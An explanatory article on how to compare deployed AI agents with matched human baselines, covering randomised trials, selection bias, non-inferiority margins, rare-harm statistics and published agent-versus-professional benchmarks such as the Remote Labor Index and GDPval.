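# Testing Deployed AI Agents Against Humans Doing the Same Task

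## What it means to test an AI agent against people

Organisations that deploy an AI agent often judge it by comparing its results with those of people who do the same job, but this comparison is easy to get wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through its own actions, such as holding a call, driving a car or finishing a project. A matched human baseline is the results of people who do the same task on comparable cases, under stated conditions as close to the agent's as the question requires.

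Take a broadband company whose AI agent answers some of the calls about bills. The agent has run for six months and a manager has to decide whether to keep it. The manager has two figures. According to the vendor, the agent answered 91 per cent of the questions in a standard test set correctly. According to the company's logs, it resolved 82 per cent of the calls it took, where "resolved" means that the customer did not ring again about the same bill within two weeks. (All figures for this company are fictional.)

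The 91 per cent is a benchmark score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets standards for trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, defines a benchmark evaluation as an assessment of a model's outputs against a fixed test set. Test questions that leak into the training data can inflate the score. Even without leakage, the score only measures answers to the test's questions, whereas real callers mumble, lose their account numbers and ask about two things at once. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) observe that AI often performs worse in real use than in the laboratory, and they suspect that unrealistic test scenarios explain part of the gap. They add that the most compelling examples tend to come up at practitioners' workshops and are hard to cite.

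The 82 per cent at least comes from real calls. But the manager doesn't know whether the company's staff would have resolved 70 per cent of those same calls or 95, and counting the AI's successes more carefully won't help. The manager needs to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same calls if the AI hadn't handled them. The staff's own resolution rate doesn't show this, because the staff took different calls.

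### Two outcomes for every call

Let Y be the outcome of a call, equal to 1 if the call is resolved and 0 if it is not. Each call has two potential outcomes, Y(AI) if the agent answers and Y(H) if a human does. The effect of using the agent on that call is Y(AI) − Y(H), but the company sees only one of the two. The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase that *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of the field, still uses to distinguish causal questions from prediction.

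When a customer reaches a person in March and the agent in April, the two calls are separate units, each with one outcome missing. They don't show how the agent would have handled the March call or how a person would have handled the April call. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates this with a headache. Someone who skipped aspirin yesterday and took it today counts as two units, since today's headache might have gone away without it.

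Suppose, though, that somebody could see everything. Here are four calls with both outcomes filled in.

| Call | Y(AI) | Y(H) | Y(AI) − Y(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Balance query | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Balance query | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Disputed charge | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4. Disputed charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

On average, the agent does worse than the staff by 0.25. If the phone menu sends balance queries to the agent and disputes to the staff, as many phone menus would, the agent resolves both of its calls and the staff resolve one of their two. The resolution rates in the logs are then 100 per cent for the agent and 50 per cent for the staff, even though the agent does not do better than a human on any of the four calls.

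This is selection bias, a distortion that arises because the cases or people compared differ for reasons linked to the outcome. Its source in this example is case mix, the blend of easy and hard cases that each side receives. Case mix is the source that company figures most obviously invite, but there are others: if callers choose for themselves, the patient ones may be the ones who stay with the agent. A little algebra separates the bias from the effect:

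Observed gap = (average of Y(AI) − Y(H) over the agent's calls) + (average of Y(H) over the agent's calls − average of Y(H) over the staff's calls)

The first bracket is the agent's real effect on the calls it took. The second is the selection bias, which is how much easier those calls would have been for a human than the calls humans took. In the example, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1 − 0.5, so the entire gap of 0.5 is bias. The company can't compute the second bracket from its logs, because nobody saw how a human would have handled the agent's calls.

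Random assignment deals with this bracket without anyone having to measure it. If the switchboard randomly assigns two of the four calls to the agent and the other two to staff, there are six equally likely assignments, with observed gaps of +0.5, 0, 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. Their average is −0.25, exactly the true average effect. Because the draw doesn't depend on what a call is about, easy calls are as likely to go to the agent as to staff. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) gives the general condition that when assignment is independent of the potential outcomes, the sample averages identify the average effect, even though the effect on any single case can't be observed. The company could therefore learn that the agent does worse on average without learning which callers it failed.

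Any one draw of four calls can mislead badly, so a real trial needs many more. Ding simulates 500 patients and a treatment with an average effect close to −0.5, which means it does harm overall. If a "perfect doctor" knows each patient's effect and treats only those the treatment will not harm, the treated patients' average outcome is about 2.2 higher than the untreated patients'. If the doctor flips a coin instead, the difference is about −0.55, close to the true effect. Call routing can distort a comparison in the same way as the perfect doctor. Sending the agent only the calls it handles well is sensible management, but it makes the raw comparison a worse test of the agent.

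Ding spells out two assumptions implicit in the notation. The first is that a call's outcome does not depend on who answers the other calls. The second is that "AI" and "H" each stand for one well-defined thing. Neither is guaranteed in a call centre. The vendor may update the agent halfway through the trial, and "a human" could be a recruit in their first week or someone with ten years on the billing desk.

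### Deciding what to measure, and on whom

A random draw makes a comparison fair, but evaluators still have to define what they are comparing. Drug regulators have a useful term for this, the estimand. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international council that harmonises rules for testing medicines, defines it as a precise description of the effect a trial sets out to measure. The description specifies the treatment and its alternative, the population, the outcome and the way of summarising it, all before the trial is designed. For the broadband company, the estimand could be the share of all weekday billing calls from March to May that would be resolved for two weeks if the agent answered first, minus the share if the current staff answered first. If the outcome were resolution by the end of the call instead, the agent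 may look much better, because a caller who gave up without complaining would count as resolved.

The randomisation unit is what a trial randomly assigns to the AI or a human, such as a customer, a case, a worker, a site or a time period. Randomising individual calls gives the company the most units, but a customer whom the agent fails on Monday may call back on Tuesday and reach a person, who then has to deal with the unresolved problem. The company can avoid this by assigning each customer to the AI or a human for the whole trial.

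If the agent takes half the calls in a shared queue, the staff have more time for theirs, so they no longer work under the conditions they would have without the agent. This is a spillover, an effect of the AI on cases or workers outside the arm it was assigned to. The remedy in the *Principles and Guidelines* is to match the unit of assignment to the way people affect one another, which here might mean assigning whole call centres or whole weeks. This makes the results less precise, because a company that assigns whole centres and has six of them has only six units, however many thousand calls they take.

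Some callers hang up when they hear a synthetic voice. Others ask for a person, and the agent transfers them, which is an escalation. An intention-to-treat comparison still counts every caller in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even if the agent handled little of the call. Callers who stay with the agent to the end may well have the simplest problems, so excluding the others would bring back the selection bias that randomisation was meant to remove.

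*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial that makes both choices. Tannenbaum's company sells the AI sales agent under test, so only the design matters here. Software randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to an arm of the trial and kept them in that arm on every return visit. The main comparison of the agent with no agent is intention-to-treat, meaning that it divides revenue by the number of assigned visitors, including those who never open the chat. The comparison with the websites' own staff instead uses the share of buyers among visitors who engage with the chat. Engagement happens after assignment, and the staff arm uses each site's usual chat window while the agent has its own. If the two windows attract different sorts of visitors, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups being compared are alike.

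Intention-to-treat is one of several defensible ways to handle escalations. ICH lists several strategies for events that interrupt a treatment, and each corresponds to a different question for the company. A company that plans to keep staff behind the agent can count the final outcome, whoever produced it. One that mainly wants to know what the agent manages alone can score every escalation as a failure. A company that plans to close its call centre needs to know what would have happened with nobody to escalate to, which a trial in which staff take over the hard calls doesn't directly show.

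### Replace, add or combine

"Is the agent any good?" can mean three different things, and arguments about deployed AI often slide between them.

If the company wants to **replace** staff, the relevant quantity is the one used so far, Y(AI) − Y(H). If it wants to **add** a service where none exists, such as on Sunday nights, when callers now hear a recorded message, the quantity is Y(AI) − Y(0), where Y(0) is the outcome with no service. Y(0) is often well above zero, because many people sort out a bill by themselves. If the company wants to **combine** the agent with staff, so that the agent answers first and staff take what it can't handle, the quantity is Y(AI+H) − Y(H), which compares the team with staff alone.

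The answers can differ without contradiction. Suppose a trial finds that the agent alone resolves 60 per cent of calls, staff 75 per cent, an unanswered line 30 per cent, and the agent with staff behind it 80 per cent. Costs aside, the company should not replace its staff. It has good reason to use the agent at night, when calls would otherwise go unanswered, provided night callers resemble those in the trial. It also has some reason to let the agent take calls first during the day, with staff behind it. The decision to cut staff depends on how the agent compares with them, so a vendor cannot justify it by citing the agent's 30-point gain over an unanswered line.

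Drug trials have close counterparts to all three. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, on what to compare a treatment with, distinguishes trials against another active treatment, trials against no treatment, and add-on trials, in which everyone receives the standard treatment and some, chosen at random, also receive the new one. It also recommends, where feasible, a trial with three arms: the new treatment, the established one, and a placebo. The placebo arm helps explain a tie between the other two. If the agent and the staff resolve the same share of calls, both may be good, or the callers may have been fine with neither. The largest shortfall against humans that still counts as a tie, called the non-inferiority margin, has to be set before the data come in. Tannenbaum's trial has arms of this kind on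 the 20 websites with staffed chat, where 10 per cent of visitors get no agent, 30 per cent get the site's staff, and the rest get one of two AI agents.

The combined case, in which a person works with an AI, is the easiest to misread. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) treat the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone as three separate decision-making systems. They study judges who decide on bail and see an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. This lets them estimate the difference in error rates between judges with the recommendation and judges without it. For the algorithm alone, they can get only upper and lower bounds, because it never decided a case by itself. They also face the selective labels problem: when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the arrested person would have done if released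 without it. The broadband company would face both problems if it tested a tool that suggests replies to staff and then tried to work out how the tool would do by itself.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that also belongs under "combine". In August 2024 the company randomly assigned customer-service workers, rather than chats. For 17 days, workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on the chats eligible for it and continued to handle the ineligible ones themselves. The experiment compares workers who have an agent to supervise with workers who don't. It does not show how the agent would perform unsupervised or on the ineligible chats.

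### What each kind of evidence can identify

Controlled tests come closest to showing how an agent and a person would each handle the same task. An agent and a paid professional can work from the same written brief, and graders can score both results, whereas a caller with a billing problem can't be served twice from the same starting point. Because both get the same tasks, differences in case mix can't explain a gap in their scores. The test measures that gap only for those tasks and working conditions, and whether real work resembles them is open to argument.

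Field experiments randomly assign real customers, cases or workers, so they can estimate an average effect for the people and period studied. That estimate includes any effects of novelty or avoidance during the trial. With longer follow-up, the same designs can also measure later outcomes and effects on human colleagues. In medicine, a study of how often an AI agrees with doctors treats the doctors' judgement as correct, so it cannot show that the AI is better than they are, whereas a trial against usual care can estimate an effect on patients.

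Trips are generally not randomly assigned to driverless cars or human drivers, so analysts build a human benchmark from crash and mileage records. The accuracy of their estimate depends on how closely that benchmark matches the rate at which human drivers would have crashed on the same trips.

Company records usually allow a comparison of before and after. People often call the earlier figure a "baseline", but the *Principles and Guidelines* warn that an earlier measurement is no substitute for a control group. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) gives the example of a service whose results improve both before and after an AI system is introduced. The later results fall below the earlier trend extended past the launch date, so the estimated effect of the system is negative. Extending the trend provides a counterfactual, but it assumes that the trend would have continued,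 which can't be confirmed from the records alone.

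## Choosing the human comparison and the margin

All of these designs need a figure for human performance, and that figure depends on how researchers obtain it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it can vary when the task is answering questions about pictures. They put the same 960 questions to people under four viewing conditions. People answered 66.9 per cent correctly when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and 81.0 per cent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 beat the lower score and only 6 beat the higher one. Whether most models outperform humans therefore depends on the viewing conditions, which developers seldom report. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this sort, and found no human baseline in 52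 of them and a time limit for the human participants in just one.

### The choices inside "human performance"

Suppose the broadband company's new recruits resolve 68 per cent of billing calls, its staff as a whole 80 per cent and its ten best people 90 per cent. An agent that resolves 82 per cent of the same calls is better than the staff average but worse than the ten best. If the company is thinking of replacing staff, it should compare the agent with whoever would otherwise take the calls. That usually means the staff as a whole, but if the agent would take the place of next spring's recruits, the company should compare it with the 68 per cent that new recruits resolve.

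Some evaluators compare the agent with the best of several people, a standard that rises quickly as people are added. If five people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them will solve it. An agent with a single attempt will look poor by comparison. Evaluators favour the agent instead when they compare the best of its five attempts with one person's only attempt.

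Very small human samples are also a problem. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) cite a case in which an image classifier was said to have exceeded human performance on the basis of a single human annotator. They advise researchers to consider whether to recruit novices, experts or both, and to exclude their own team, because its members have fixed ideas about how to do the task. Their framework has three principles: design the test around the differences between human and machine cognition, give both sides matching trials, and follow standard good practice for psychology experiments.

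Their worked example shows that the choice of cases can decide the result. They analysed answers from 134 people recruited online. Each person studied five examples from each of five families of computer-generated objects, then a single example of a new family, and had to sort fresh objects into the right families. On hard trials with the familiar families, the algorithm scored 79.6 per cent and people 71.9 per cent, so a test limited to those families would have favoured the algorithm. On hard trials with the new family, the algorithm scored 36.7 per cent and people 70.4 per cent.

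A test can also miss a weakness if all its cases come from one source. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues trained a neural network to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. It scored 99.95 per cent on new drawings like those it had trained on, and people scored 88.4 per cent. The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or width of the lines, though people did about as well with white lines as with black. The broadband company runs a similar risk if it tests its agent only on calls from before a tariff change.

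**Tools and information** can bias a comparison by accident. The V\* benchmark asks about small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95 per cent, but people in Kang and colleagues' study reached at most 60.6 per cent on a sample of its questions. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the answer formats and question sets differed, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 models of the more capable type answered correctly, while no more than two in five people did under any condition, a result that a zoom button might have changed.

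The comparison can also put the AI at a disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions, practice rounds and attention checks, while models get only the question. A call-centre agent without access to customer accounts is similarly handicapped, as are doctors tested without their usual resources.

**Time and pay** affect people far more than they affect software. An algorithm doesn't tire, as Cowley and colleagues point out, so a long session can make people look worse than a short one would. In the blog post *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (2024), Collins discusses a comparison of ChatGPT with doctors who answered 195 medical questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22 per cent of the doctors'. Collins finds the mediocrity of the doctors' answers the more striking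 result. Doctors' replies to strangers online are a poor measure of how they perform in a consultation. An evaluator who gives people unlimited time and large bonuses makes the opposite mistake and sets a standard that no real workplace meets.

Somebody also has to judge the results. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. On telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model that had learned to match the benchmark makers' judgements would appear to understand people better than people do. A call centre would make an equivalent mistake if it used the agent's own script to define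 correct answers, because staff would lose marks whenever they departed from it for a good reason. There is also reason to hide from judges which answers came from the agent, since judges who recognise its style and dislike it would bias the result against it.

The last choice is whether the people in the comparison are allowed to use AI. If they aren't, the company could be measuring a way of working that its staff have already given up, and some workers will no longer agree to work without AI.

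An older review, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), found so many faults of this kind in tests of language understanding that it rejected the "superhuman" claims of the time. It added that the same faults made it impossible to conclude that humans were still better.

### Equal conditions or normal ones

Whether the AI agent and the humans should work under identical conditions depends on what the comparison is for.

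*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they know more than their clumsy handling suggests. Readers who hesitate to say that a machine "knows" anything can use the definition in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), where competence is the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

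A researcher comparing competence has to remove whatever keeps either side from showing it. Firestone describes three ways: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on humans, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. Cowley and colleagues did some of this in their sorting task. They used invented objects so that people couldn't draw on a lifetime of seeing real ones, and showed blurred reminder images so that people's limited memory wouldn't count against them.

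A comparison can be unfair even when people and machines get identical materials, as Funke and colleagues found when they re-examined an experiment on recognising objects from fragments. The original researchers had cropped photographs, or reduced their resolution, until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, a tiny further reduction lowered the share of people who got it right by 0.71, while the drop for machines on the same fragments was only 0.14. The original researchers concluded that human vision relied on features that the machines lacked, but they had selected the fragments by testing people. When Funke and colleagues instead used the smallest fragments that a neural network could recognise, its drop was 0.99, so the network also had a sharp threshold, but on different fragments.

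This case illustrates one of the five items on Funke and colleagues' checklist, aligning experimental conditions. The other four are isolating the property under study, not assuming that one mechanism that can do a task is the only one that can, testing whether a finding generalises, and not reading human habits into machines. Most of the list concerns how a system reaches its answers, so a company choosing what to deploy mainly needs the items on aligning conditions and testing generalisation.

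That company needs to measure performance, because an agent that knows every tariff but mishears account numbers still leaves the caller with the wrong bill. Each side should therefore work as it would after the decision: staff with their screens, their breaks and a colleague to ask, and the agent with its account access and whatever supervision the company intends to pay for. If the company takes the screens away from staff to match an agent that has none, the comparison may be fair, but it will be between two ways of working that the company doesn't plan to use. The company does need to give both sides the same cases and score them in the same way.

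The worst designs mix the two approaches by restricting people to control the conditions while giving the AI its full working set-up. Such a test measures neither relative competence nor the effect of deployment, and its result will usually overstate how well the AI does compared with people.

### What developers should disclose

Readers can spot such problems only if the people who ran the test describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for AI developers that test whether their models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It has two levels, a minimum and "full credit". Its criteria for human baselines are listed below.

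| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important difference from the AI's test |
| Their working conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems on the day |
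| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Details that support the reason, and a defence of the substitute with its main uncertainties |

McCaslin and colleagues accept two main reasons for having no human baseline. Testing humans may be infeasible, for instance because it would break the law, or it may be uninformative because earlier models already score far above experts. The baseline could be replaced by a threshold set by a panel of experts or, when the model being tested is less capable, by a stronger model's score.

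Poorly motivated participants could produce a low human score, which would make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a sales brochure, the same low score would make a product look more useful than it is, so STREAM's questions about human baselines also apply well to deployed agents. However, STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, and a developer could earn full credit for honestly describing a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard and found that the developers supplied many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

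### How much worse is acceptable

Once the company has chosen its human comparison, it has to decide how close the agent must come to human performance. An agent that costs less or answers at once may be worth having even if it resolves slightly fewer calls. *A Bayesian framework to evaluate non-inferiority in randomized controlled trials* (2025) makes the same point about medicine, where a non-inferiority trial suits a new treatment with some other advantage, such as lower cost or fewer side effects.

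A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the agent performs as well as the staff. Suppose the company gives the staff and the agent 100 calls each, and the staff resolve 80 and the agent 70. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from the agent being about 22 percentage points worse to 2 points better. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, but the agent could easily be far worse than the staff. If the trial is small enough, almost any agent will show no significant difference.

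A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the agent. Let p(AI) and p(H) be the true success rates and Δ the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the agent is unacceptably worse:

p(AI) − p(H) ≤ −Δ

The company then needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. With n cases in each arm, the observed difference D has the standard error

SE = √( [p(AI)(1 − p(AI)) + p(H)(1 − p(H))] / n )

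The agent passes if D − 1.96 × SE is greater than −Δ, meaning the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies above −Δ. An agent that is worse by exactly the margin Δ will then pass in only 2.5 per cent of trials, the one-sided error rate.

The company also wants a good agent to have a fair chance of passing. Suppose the agent and the staff are in truth equally good, so that D varies around zero from one trial to the next. D will be higher than −0.84 × SE in 80 per cent of trials. The agent passes when D is higher than −Δ + 1.96 × SE. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, known as the power of the trial, these two thresholds have to coincide, which gives Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. With both success rates at 80 per cent, solving for n gives

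n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / Δ² ≈ 2.51 / Δ²

A margin of 5 points (Δ = 0.05) therefore needs about 1,000 cases per arm, and a margin of 2 points needs about 6,300, because halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed.

According to *Through the looking glass*, a tutorial on non-inferiority, planners usually assume equal success rates. The required number of cases falls considerably if the agent is a little better than staff and rises steeply if it is a little worse. The table shows the approximate number of cases needed per arm when staff resolve 80 per cent.

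| Margin | Agent truly 1 point worse | Agent truly equal | Agent truly 1 point better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 320 | 250 | 200 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 1,000 | 680 |
| 2 points | 25,600 | 6,300 | 2,700 |

These numbers assume independent cases. If the company randomises customers who ring several times each, or whole call centres, it needs more.

If staff resolve 80 per cent of calls, the margin is 5 points and each arm has about 1,000 calls, an agent that resolves 79 per cent passes, because the interval for the difference runs from −4.5 to +2.5 points. An agent that resolves 78 per cent fails because its interval, from −5.6 to +1.6 points, extends below −5, even though its shortfall is not statistically significant.

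No formula gives the margin. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that it should be the smallest difference that matters, and that researchers can find it by asking expert clinicians and patients. A broadband company would similarly ask its customers as well as its finance department. On a million calls a year, a 5-point drop in the resolution rate would leave 50,000 more bills unresolved. Among publicly funded British trials that set the margin as a difference in percentages, *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median of 8 points, with the middle half between 3 and 10. These figures reflect custom in medical trials and are no guide to how much worse a given service can acceptably perform.

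The margin also has to be smaller than the improvement staff make over no help. If 76 per cent of callers with a simple query would resolve it without help, and 80 per cent do with help from staff, an agent that does nothing would fall within a 5-point margin of the staff.

*Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials* explains that researchers can state a margin as a difference or as a ratio, and that the choice changes the number of cases they need. It also changes how many extra failures the margin allows. A margin of 5 percentage points lets failures rise by a quarter if staff fail on 20 per cent of calls, but by half if staff fail on 10 per cent.

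Escalation makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the agent hands 40 per cent of its calls to staff, who resolve them as well as they would have from the start, and does 8 points worse than staff on the calls it keeps. The shortfall across all calls in the agent's arm is 60 per cent of 8, or 4.8 points, which is inside the margin. A company that plans to dismiss the staff who take the escalated calls can't rely on this result.

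### Harms too rare for the trial to show

A trial of 1,000 calls per arm is much too small to detect an error that happens once in 10,000 calls, such as cutting off a phone line that a customer's medical alarm depends on. Most trials of that size would contain no such error in either arm.

The number of cases observed without a harm determines how high a rate of harm the company can rule out. If a harm has probability p on each independent case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with seeing none, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 calls without a harm, the company can rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it needs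 30,000 cases without a harm, or about 47,000 cases in total if one harm occurs.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 3,000 of the 30,000 calls came from customers over 75, the company has only ruled out a rate above 1 in 1,000 for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. A company that learns of disconnected alarms only through complaints could easily record 30,000 calls with no incidents even though several alarms were disconnected.

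Even a sound figure of this sort doesn't show how the agent compares with people. If staff make the error once in 100,000 calls, an agent that has handled 30,000 calls without the error could still make it ten times as often as they do. If the vendor replaces the model, the company can't simply apply the old count to the new model.

### Whether people are the right bar

Some critics would drop the comparison with ordinary people, because ordinary people may do the job badly. In the company's example, one caller in five still has an unresolved bill after speaking to staff, so an agent that matches the staff still provides a mediocre service. People raise the same objection to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

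Matching human performance doesn't prove that an agent is good, but this is a weaker reason to reject the comparison when deciding whether to deploy one. If a company turns down an agent that scores 82 per cent because it wants 95, its callers are left with staff who score 80. The company can compare the agent with the staff it would replace and also set an absolute limit on errors that nobody should make. The opposite mistake is to score a machine against an inflated idea of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Evaluators can avoid this by measuring real people on the same cases.

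Every copy of a model can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose staff and agent each mishandle 1 per cent of 10,000 calls a day. If staff err independently of one another, there will be about 100 bad calls a day and seldom more than 120. The agent could have the same average by handling every call correctly on 99 days in a hundred and mishandling all 10,000 on the other, when it misreads a new tariff. A 30-day trial has a 74 per cent chance of missing every such day, in which case the agent would appear flawless. The company would underestimate the risk if it applied the rule of three to 300,000 clean calls, because for this fault it has observed only 30 independent days. The rule then gives an upper limit of 3/30, or one disastrous day in ten.

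Human errors aren't fully independent either, because staff who learned from the same manual repeat its mistakes. AI models also don't all fail together. Of the 518 questions that people in Kang and colleagues' study answered correctly under the best viewing condition, only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more of eleven strong models. This gives some hope for using one model to check another, but it isn't evidence about copies of a single model, which is what a company normally deploys. Comparing averages is still worthwhile, but the company should also record the worst day, test the agent on deliberately unusual inputs, and roll it out gradually to limit how many callers a shared fault can reach.

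The third objection is that the real option is a team of people and AI, which the usual comparison of one against the other leaves out. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that researchers should shift their attention from AI systems that beat people to these teams. They write that the field conventionally treats a problem as solved once a system working alone surpasses a human baseline, and that this steers developers towards replacing workers and leaves useful abilities unmeasured, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that a team can do worse with the most accurate AI than with a less accurate one, because people struggle to predict when it will be wrong.

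A company could reject the part of this argument about what developers ought to build and still need to test the team of staff and AI. If unaided staff resolve 80 per cent of calls, an agent 82 per cent, and staff with AI help 88 per cent, then beating unaided staff is a poor reason to install the agent unless the saving is worth the difference between the agent and the team. The company also has to measure the team's advantage, because Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Schmutz and colleagues which found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. On a night line with nobody on duty, the team isn't an option.

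Kulveit and colleagues would keep cheap benchmarks of AI alone for screening, and add simulated human partners for quick development work and tests with real people for systems close to deployment. They concede that tests with real people are slow and expensive, and that people vary. As a first study, they suggest using real software problems from public code repositories under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working together in real time, and the two working at different times. Besides counting solved problems, researchers would record how often people rightly accept or overrule the AI, and test whether people are more or less capable without it afterwards. Because all four conditions use the same tasks, the study would show whether the AI beats the person and whether the team beats both. The answer would still depend on whom the researchers recruit, because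 some people are much better than others at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues regard measuring that skill as one of the first things to get right.

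## Controlled tests of agents against paid professionals

The broadband company can run a controlled test by giving its agent and its staff the same written work. Suppose it takes 200 old billing disputes and removes the original replies. The agent and a group of experienced staff get the same letters, account histories and tariff sheets, and each side writes a reply to every dispute. Judges then read each pair of replies side by side and choose the one they would rather send.

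Ideally the grading is blind, meaning the judges don't know which reply is the agent's. The company has to delete names, put both replies in the same format, shuffle their order and remove giveaways such as an automatic signature, without altering the substance. It can then check the blinding by asking the judges to guess which replies came from the AI. If they guess right far more than half the time, the blinding failed.

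In published tests of this kind, the best AI agents' results have ranged from a 2.5 per cent success rate to well above expert level. Models improved quickly between tests, but much of the variation comes from what each test uses as its human comparison.

### Finished work as the bar

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the input files, and three judges decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation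 rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of the projects (six). Judges found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. Agents commonly submitted videos a few seconds long when the brief asked for several minutes. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1 per cent, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) lists that model at 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3) or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8).

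Part of the rise comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. Human Progress' *a significant increase in digital labor automation* reports that the July results also used "stronger agent scaffolding". Scaffolding can greatly affect scores. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with a standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with one that lets it reuse its earlier reasoning. A company that buys a model without the scaffolding used in the test can't count on the published score.

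The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that freelancers botched or abandoned, so its human results include no failures. If a second freelancer had tried each project from the same brief, some of those attempts would also have fallen short of the first freelancer's work, but nobody has measured how many. The 41.3 per cent therefore shows how often the agent's work would pass as a competent finished job, not how the agent compares with the next freelancer a client might hire.

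Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, which makes the index harder for agents than freelance work as a whole. But they also left out jobs that require talking with a client or a team, where agents may well do worse.

The grading was also not blind. Judges knew which work was the professional's, and their training warned them about typical AI faults. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when almost everything fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The researchers also rechecked every pass, and they checked 50 random comparisons for wrongful failures. They found none, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, which is more than the best agent's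 whole score at the time. Errors of that size matter much less when an agent scores 41 per cent.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to grade blind in *GDPval*. They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. The 220 tasks in the public set took these experts nearly seven hours each on average. Other experts in the same occupation then read the request and reference files and ranked the unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour per comparison. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons with the human work. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

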